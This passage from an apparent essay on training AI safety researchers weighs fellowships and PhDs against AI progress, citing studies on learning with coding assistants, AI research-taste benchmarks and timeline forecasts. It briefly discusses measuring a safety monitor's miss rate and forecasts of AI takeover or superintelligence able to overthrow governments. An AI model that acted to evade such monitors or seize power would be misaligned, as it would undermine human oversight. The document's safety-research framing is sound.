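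Project C could work the same way. In the earlier example, the monitor's miss rate was 10 percentage points higher in long jobs, but the margin of error was about 14 points. If ten newcomers each ran the same experiment and found the same rates overall, the margin would shrink to about 4.5 points, and the safety team would have a clear answer. Each newcomer would get less practice at designing a study, since the group would have to agree on one design. To make up for some of that, each could first propose a design and defend it to the others.

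## What trainees learn when AI does the work

A newcomer on project B, the study of a tiny network, can now ask an AI agent to train the network, switch off parts of it, plot the results and draft the paper. The summer's work may produce the same findings but teach the newcomer much less. Even a newcomer who does everything by hand may learn skills that employers no longer value because they can use the same agent.

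### Learning with an assistant

Some of the best evidence on how delegation affects learning comes from an Anthropic fellow's project. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that had access to their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

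People who had the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. People with the chatbot finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people working alone ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the chatbot users by how they had worked.

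| Use of the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

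People who asked the chatbot only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no chatbot. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the most curious or able may have asked better questions. The table is a reason to try telling fellows to ask for explanations, but it doesn't show that this would work.

Shen and Tamkin's chatbot was GPT-4o, an old model, and they expected agents that need less typing to harm learning more. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built better pages but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help. The students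 who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete pages, and they did worse after adjusting for that head start.

Among students who used the agent, novices built pages as accurate as those of experienced students but understood their own work less well. An employer who sees only a finished project would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

Trainees may learn less with AI partly because they put in less effort. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI could not later recall any line of their code, compared with 4% of students who had worked without it. But the students without AI had also worked for longer (24 minutes instead of 16), and remembering a line matters little if AI can rewrite it.

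A more practical test is whether people can maintain what they built. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a result from Sankaranarayanan, who compared unrestricted use of AI with a more structured form of help. Both groups were equally productive at first. When they later had to maintain code without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group.

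All of this evidence concerns short programming tasks, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on a research fellowship. In a twelve-week fellowship, a fellow could spend the time an agent saves on something more instructive. If agents made projects go four times as fast, newcomers would learn whether their choices of project work out in 18 months instead of six years. They might then become worse programmers but better at judging which projects are workable, though not at judging whether anyone needs the results.

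AI can also save mentors time. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) found that 12 of the 13 junior software developers interviewed no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. A mentor who spends less of the weekly hour on syntax has more time to explain why an experiment is a bad idea. But most of the developers thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

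### What employers expect to need

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgment, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. They still mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but most of the technical organisations thought that people who start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

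The interviewees also reported that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. Senior engineers noticed when AI had designed a program badly, while juniors often accepted the code and built tangled software that somebody had to rewrite. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, is more encouraging for newcomers. It concludes that people can learn to work well with AI, and that seniority does not reliably give them this skill.

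Employers can be wrong about their future needs. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked but thought the broad picture was still right.

If the employers are right, the three projects need to be compared again. B ranked above project C, the monitoring question, because B taught more. Suppose that 12 of B's 15 percentage points of improvement come from skill at carrying out experiments and 3 from judgment, while C's 8 points split evenly between the two. With the other inputs unchanged, C overtakes B once skill at carrying out experiments loses about 60% of its value. If that skill becomes worthless, C is worth 0.08 researcher-years and B is worth 0.02.

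### How good AI's judgment is

That comparison assumes that human judgment keeps its value, which depends partly on how good AI's judgment becomes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of judgment, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, which kept programming ability out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor.

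Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt set the standard. The score for a model is

efficiency = processor time the expert needed ÷ processor time the model needed to reach the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring processor time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

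This weakens the case for project B, whose main lesson was how to design tests of a guess. Human experts kept more of an advantage in the skill that project C teaches, judging whether a difference is real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. But repeating experiments is a simple habit that developers may soon train models to adopt, so this advantage is a poor basis for a newcomer's career.

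TasteVal's tasks also suit AI, because each has a clear score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. TasteVal also doesn't test how well someone chooses a problem. None of the models' submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified for originality contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts'.

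#### Judging proposals before there are results

Alignment researchers often have to choose a project before they have anything to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences among safety proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

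Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

TASTE did not include Opus 5.5, but that model's newer design can't fully explain the different results, because Opus 5 was tested on both TASTE and TasteVal. Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks with visible scores, yet was near chance on TASTE. In TasteVal, a model that chose a poor experiment soon got a poor score and could try something else. In TASTE, it had one chance to judge a written plan, with no result to learn from.

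TasteVal scores models against the experiments' actual results, while TASTE scores them on agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. A model could score badly on TASTE for preferring proposals that would have worked better than the ones the researchers chose.

Fable 5 struggled partly because it focused on how well each proposal answered its question, though the instructions told researchers and models not to dwell on that. The models made this mistake mostly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so better prompting or training might close much of the gap.

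The researchers' lead is also smaller than it looks from the 77% figure. Baig and colleagues report that before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Only judgments they had discussed and felt strongly confident about were clearly better, at 68% before a two-point gap was also required. The models had no such discussion. Researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about what would work, or weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

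A single mentor's opinion that one question is better than another is therefore weak evidence, which is another reason for newcomers not to rely on predicting their mentor's choices.

#### Results since the summer

Models newer than those in the August paper seem to have no published TASTE scores. Broader assessments are consistent with AI being strongest where results are easy to check. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, rated the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. On TasteVal, the same model's estimated efficiency was 1.68 times that of the best experts, though the margin of error included values below 1. Together, these results suggest that a researcher's job involves more than designing experiments for a well-defined task.

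In November, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

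### When routine work no longer pays for training

In the apprenticeship models described earlier, novices work in exchange for training. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask what happens when AI can do much of that work.

Their answer depends on a ratio:

expertise leverage = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. Below *e*, training gets shorter and the expert has less knowledge left to sell, so further progress in AI can end the arrangement. Another version of the paper compares what the trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone.

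The simplified apprenticeship model shows where *e* comes from. There, the expert's free first lesson brought the novice to 1/*e*, or 37%, of a trained person's output. If AI alone produces less than 37%, the novice is already ahead of it when they start working, and nothing has to change. If AI produces 50%, a novice below that level has nothing to offer. The expert must teach them up to 50% for free and can trade only the remaining knowledge for work. If *a* is AI's output as a share of a trained person's, and *a* is above 1/*e*, the apprenticeship lasts

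*T* = ln(1/*a*) / *r*

At an interest rate *r* of 20%, the original five years falls to 3.5 years when AI produces 50% of a trained person's output, 1.1 years when it produces 80%, and zero when it produces 100%.

But AI can also make trained people more productive. If a trained person produced twice as much with AI as before, and AI alone produced half as much as that person used to, the ratio would be four, which is above *e*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) uses the example of a law firm. Junior lawyers who no longer review routine documents start on harder work and finish training sooner, so the partners profit from them for less time. The firm still gains from hiring them if AI raises the value of that harder work enough.

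Fellowships depend less on this bargain because philanthropists pay the stipend. But they still need mentors, some of whom volunteer partly to advance their own projects. The $43,200 that MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and compute would pay for about 150 average Opus 5.5 runs on TasteVal. Mentors who only want experiments done may soon prefer to use AI, and those who keep mentoring will be people who want to teach or who need something AI can't yet do.

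Employers have a similar choice, which strengthens the case for philanthropic support. If juniors' work no longer covers the cost of training them, fewer employers will provide training, and a fellowship is more likely to add training that nobody else would have paid for. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano suggests subsidies as one remedy and points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment.

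Money alone isn't enough, though. Garicano argues that training must also get people more quickly to the "supervision threshold", the level of skill at which they can oversee AI instead of competing with it, and that this threshold will keep rising. A fellow who spent a subsidised summer on work that an agent does better would still be below the threshold.

### Learning to check AI research

Somebody still has to decide whether to believe research that AI produces. In alignment, they can't rely only on another copy of the same system to check it, because the system's trustworthiness may be in doubt. Checking the research takes some of the skills that delegating work to AI seems to weaken, especially finding errors.

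Project B could become a useful exercise in checking. The clock network is small enough for a mentor to establish how it works. The mentor could then ask an agent for twenty explanations of it, half of them deliberately flawed, and the newcomer would design tests to tell which are sound. The mentor should count false alarms as well as missed flaws, because a newcomer who rejects all twenty catches every flaw but rejects the sound explanations too. Nobody needs another explanation of the network, but the newcomer would be practising on a problem where the mentor knows the answer.

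On project C, the agent could run the coding jobs while the newcomer decides how many jobs are enough and what the safety team should believe. In the earlier example, an agent could correctly report that the monitor's miss rate more than doubled in long jobs, and the newcomer would have to notice that the difference might be due to chance.

The discussions in TASTE suggest a way to practise choosing questions. Two newcomers could score a set of proposals separately, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores before seeing which proposals experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues share their data with AI safety researchers on request. The experienced researchers' preferences don't show how the projects would turn out, so a programme should also include some older proposals whose outcomes are now known.

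Newcomers probably still need to do some work by hand, but a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In an early trial for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. A mentor could instead copy Balepur and colleagues and check whether newcomers have delegated too much by occasionally giving them twenty minutes to change their own experiment without the agent.

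What a newcomer should delegate depends on what the project is meant to teach them. Someone on project C who needs to learn how to weigh evidence can let an agent write the code that launches the jobs, while someone who needs to learn debugging should fix that code themselves. Nanda's advice to make predictions applies to both. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 think longer between experiments, it often predicted the results and listed reasons to stop an experiment early.

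## How timelines change the argument

In the earlier comparison of the three projects, the newcomer had eight more working years to use what they had learned. By November 2026, some forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human researchers within a year or two. A shorter timeline (a forecast of when AI will match or surpass human experts) reduces the value of training much more than the value of findings that somebody can use next month.

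Here is the same comparison, in researcher-years, with only the number of working years changed.

| Working years left | A: replication | B: small model | C: monitoring question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Project B, the small network, loses its lead on short timelines because nearly all of its value comes from training the newcomer. It beats project C, the monitoring question, only if the newcomer has more than about 2.4 working years left, and it beats project A, the replication, only if they have more than about 3.3. With one year left, B is worth slightly less than the mentor's time it takes.

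### When training pays for itself

These figures leave out the trainee's own time, which matters more the longer the training lasts. Suppose somebody could start useful alignment research today. Count a year of that work as one unit, and let *H* be the number of years before AI makes their research unnecessary or too late to matter. Direct work then produces *H* units. Alternatively, they could train for *D* years, producing *o* units a year in the meantime, and produce *g* units a year afterwards. Training comes out ahead if

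*oD* + *g*(*H* − *D*) > *H*

which rearranges to

*H* > *D*(*g* − *o*) / (*g* − 1)

If a student is half as productive during a five-year PhD as they would be in a job, and the PhD then doubles their output, it takes 5 × 1.5 ÷ 1 = 7.5 years from the first day to make up for the lost output. A three-month fellowship that adds 20%, with the same output during training, takes 0.25 × 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.9 years.

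The break-even time depends heavily on how much the PhD improves a researcher's output. If it raised output by only 20%, breaking even would take 17.5 years, and if it tripled output, 6.25 years. Even a very large improvement couldn't bring the time below five years, because a student who is less productive than they would be in a job falls further behind until they graduate.

Improvement counts only if it would not have happened otherwise. If the net improvement is 3%, as assumed earlier for a single project, a three-month fellowship needs about 4.4 years instead of 0.9.

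Nobody knows *H*, so a prospective student has to consider several values. Suppose there are equal chances that 3 or 15 years are left.

| | 3 years left | 15 years left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Five-year PhD | 1.5 | 22.5 | 12 |

The PhD is better than direct work on average, even though in half of the cases time runs out before the student graduates. It gains 7.5 units if AI comes late and loses only 1.5 if AI comes early. But a year of work may be worth more if AI comes early. If it is worth five times as much, the two options tie at 15 units, and if it is worth more than that, direct work is better.

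### How much weight to give short timelines

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written when AI seemed much further away, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for investing in people early. He wrote that research on a distant danger suffers from "nearsightedness". It may address the wrong danger, or solve a problem others would have solved anyway. Skills, money and supporters hold their value better because people can redirect them. Ord thought that specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later, while early work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much.

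The exceptions include some research that has to start early because each step depends on the one before, and some early research that shows which risks are credible or attracts other scientists. Ord also warned that a movement could lose its values or collapse if it grows too quickly.

The argument relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Because that left 25 to 35 years, Ord recommended more growth and self-improvement over the next decade, and more research on specific risks afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule the balance should already be shifting towards research. The point about redirecting skills still holds, and it is a reason to teach a newcomer to run careful experiments rather than make them an expert on clock networks.

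Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, whereas many others will have time to prepare for AI that comes later. The report compares an extra unit of work on the two cases:

value if soon ÷ value if later = (*p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. Total work matters because, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of research therefore helps less when the total is larger.

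Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These make work on the early case about three times as valuable as work on the later case, even though the early case was much less likely. A second model assumed that work today attracts more work later, and it made work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

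Without the probabilities, the weight that the PhD example needs is 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. The PhD and direct work tie at a weight of 5, so the two models favor different choices. The inputs were also very uncertain. Only five people estimated each one, and the weight in the first model could range from 0.7 to 90 depending on whose estimates one uses. "Soon" meant within 20 years, so it would have covered most of today's short and long timelines.

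If the number of researchers keeps growing at Kidd's more recent figure of 25% a year, the total work done by year 15 will be about 15 times the total done by year 3 (1.25¹²), which again gives a weight of 15. Any steady growth above about 14% a year gives a weight of more than 5. So in a fast-growing field, diminishing returns alone could make direct work the better choice in the example.

But other differences between short and long timelines may reduce the weight that short ones deserve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares cases in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a slower transition carries less risk that a few people seize power. Before allowing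 for how likely each case is, work aimed at the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce the risk of AI takeover by 30 to 50% more than work aimed at the 2035 case to be equally worthwhile.

Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately should focus on short timelines. Funders may do better to focus on 2035, since there is little time before 2027 to start projects or to train and onboard new researchers. A newcomer who still needs training is in much the same position as the funders, and so should not simply give short timelines the weight that an experienced researcher would.

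### The argument over doctorates

In early 2023 an adviser at 80,000 Hours argued that the decision to do a PhD depends much more on how well somebody suits a particular programme than on timelines. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was then July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. But Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it already existed. If the 9% is ignored, somebody who delayed their career by six years would keep 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would therefore be worth it if it slightly more than doubled their impact. The adviser thought the true uncertainty was even wider than Metaculus's.

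This calculation is too generous to the PhD because it counts someone who graduates a month before AGI arrives as having lost nothing, though they would have only a month to use the degree. It also leaves out the value of research done during the PhD, which makes it too harsh. The adviser made that point separately, citing Collin Burns, who had written an important paper in the second year of a doctorate.

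A commenter with shorter timelines replied that forecast dates had moved closer, so fewer people should be doing PhDs, and people would need a better fit than before to justify starting one. The adviser doubted that it made sense to decide centrally how many people should take each route.

In the break-even formula, fit mostly changes *g*, and raising *g* from 1.2 to 3 cuts the time a PhD needs from 17.5 years to 6.25. If the time left is probably somewhere in that range, the adviser is right that fit can decide the matter. If it is almost certainly less than five years, even a perfect fit can't make the degree worthwhile on the formula's assumptions.

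In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord was also fairly relaxed about slow investments, such as completing a PhD and training promising students. Ord gave a 1 in 5 chance of AI transforming the world within five years, so a project that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guessed that it would remain their best option about half the time once timelines were considered. Ord also thought that people working on AI risk might already be planning too much around short timelines.

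The 80% figure covers only the risk of finishing too late. It fits a book better than a doctorate, because a book can have most of its effect soon after people read it, while a doctorate needs years of later work to justify the time spent on it. Ord did point out that safety work is likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises people who mainly want skills or credibility to consider direct work instead, especially if they think timelines might be short.

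In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, MATS director Kidd suggested that newcomers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, estimate how much good each plan would do, and follow the plan that scores highest when that estimate is multiplied by the probability of AGI at that date. Kidd worried that many newcomers were giving up everything else for research that would be useful only if AGI came soon, even though they lacked the experience to contribute much if it did.

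The exercise is flawed because it scores each plan only for the date it was designed for. In the example with 3 or 15 years left, the PhD would score 0.5 × 22.5 = 11.25 and direct work only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But direct work would also produce 15 units if AI came late, and the true averages were 12 for the PhD and 9 for direct work. Newcomers would do better to score every plan on every date.

One reader replied that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful. A few newcomers had contributed within a year, though they generally already had a background in machine learning. Several respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. The reader added that being one of 300 researchers seemed more useful than being one of 1,500, much like Cotton-Barratt's point about diminishing returns.

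#### Closed doors and early exits

The formula assumes that a newcomer could do useful research straight away, but many can't get a research job. If someone without an offer would produce 0.3 units a year working alone, a PhD in which they produce 0.5 is better from the first year, whatever the timeline. This is a strong argument for a PhD for someone whom safety organisations have already rejected, provided that the PhD lets them work on safety. It doesn't apply to someone who has an offer but wants to do a PhD first.

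A student can also leave early. Suppose the PhD adds 20 percentage points to their output each year, and a student with three years left realises after two that only one remains and takes a job. They produce 0.5 × 2 + 1.4 × 1 = 2.4 units instead of the 1.5 they would have produced by staying. Work in the short case would then have to be worth 12.5 times as much, instead of 5 times, for direct work to tie with the PhD.

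The option to leave is valuable only if students can tell when to use it. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people expected AGI soon in late 2024 and early 2025, became more sceptical later in 2025, and in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A student who started in autumn 2024 and followed these shifts in opinion would have had reasons to leave, stay and leave again within two years.

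Applying to a PhD keeps more options open than enrolling in one. An application takes a few days to a few weeks, and somebody who applies in December usually has until the following September to decide. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that people who have finished a fellowship without firm plans apply, and suggests they tell the prospective supervisor that they might not start.

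The formula also averages over findings that may differ greatly in value. Most doctoral papers may change nothing, but one that solves a safety problem could justify the whole degree before the student graduates. A student who thinks timelines may be short should therefore choose questions like project C, where somebody could use the answer this year. Their work could then be useful even if advanced AI arrived before they finished the degree.

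Finally, the formula counts every year of work equally. If nearsightedness is a serious problem, the last years before powerful AI arrives may be the most valuable, because researchers will be able to study systems much like the powerful ones. That favours people who will have just finished training by then, and is worst for people who will be halfway through.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecast AI timelines became much shorter in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate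 all white-collar work before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecasts was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned a much longer timeline. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

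In a discussion published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

The next table shows how much each kind of training would gain or lose compared with direct work if some of these dates were exactly right, in years of an untrained researcher's output. The one-year programme is an invented example that raises output by 30%, and trainees in all three columns are half as productive during training.

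| Forecast | Years left | Three-month fellowship | One-year programme | Five-year PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2027 | 1 | +0.03 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Patel, by 2030 | 3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Ord, median 2038 | 12 | +2.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Erdil, median 2040 | 14 | +2.6 | +3.4 | +6.5 |

Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to replace AI researchers, while Ord forecasts when AI could take over the world if it were misaligned. Human alignment researchers might still have useful work after the first milestone, such as checking the AIs' research. The first row is therefore probably too pessimistic about training, unless AI advances very quickly after that point.

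A median also doesn't show how wide the range of possible timelines is. Suppose, as a simplified version of Erdil's view, that there is a 15% chance of 3 years left and an 85% chance of 14. The PhD then beats direct work unless work in the short case is worth about 25 times as much as work in the long case. If the chance of 3 years is 60%, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view, direct work wins once work in the short case is worth about three times as much. Under either forecast, the choice depends on how much extra weight short timelines deserve.

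Forecasts can also change in less time than it takes a student to graduate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Future updates could make timelines shorter or longer. If companies or governments slowed AI development, as Lifland and colleagues urge, trainees would have longer to use what they learned.

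### Which training still makes sense

If only about a year is left, there is little time for general training. A fellowship barely makes up for the time it takes, and only if we generously assume a 20% gain, so the findings would have to justify most of the project. Project C could still be worth doing, but B could not. Brief retraining for experienced people looks better. A five-week course for engineers that produced nothing useful in itself but made them 30% more productive at safety work would make up for the lost time in about five months.

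With three years left, a good fellowship makes sense and a one-year programme is marginal. A new PhD makes sense mainly for people who can do useful safety research from the start, have no better post available, or are ready to leave early. New fellows would hardly have time to become supervisors, so the field could not count on them to train a second generation.

If timelines are twelve years or longer, all three kinds of training can be worthwhile, and the PhD benefits most from the extra time. The skills must also stay valuable as AI improves, so a long programme has reason to spend more of its time on developing judgment.

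A funder can prepare for both short and long timelines by paying some people to do urgent research now and others to train for years, whereas a single newcomer can't do both at once. This is a reason for the field to keep funding some doctorates even if most newcomers should not start one. How many it should fund depends on the same disputed weights.

There is little sign that programmes have become shorter as forecast dates for advanced AI have moved closer. MATS's main programme is slightly longer than it was in winter 2023–24, and the Cooperative AI Foundation still supports doctoral students for up to three years. Kidd's aim of getting people into safety careers faster fits short timelines better than MATS's longest extension does. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes an extension will finish between October 2027 and April 2028, around or after when Lifland and colleagues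 expect AI to replace human AI researchers.

Extending a MATS fellowship could still be a good use of the fellow's time if they are already doing research that a safety team needs, because little would be lost even if AI came early. It is harder to defend for a fellow who is still mainly practising. MATS could fund extensions three months at a time, and ask before each renewal whether anyone would use the next three months' findings and whether the fellow has a job offer that would let them start work sooner.
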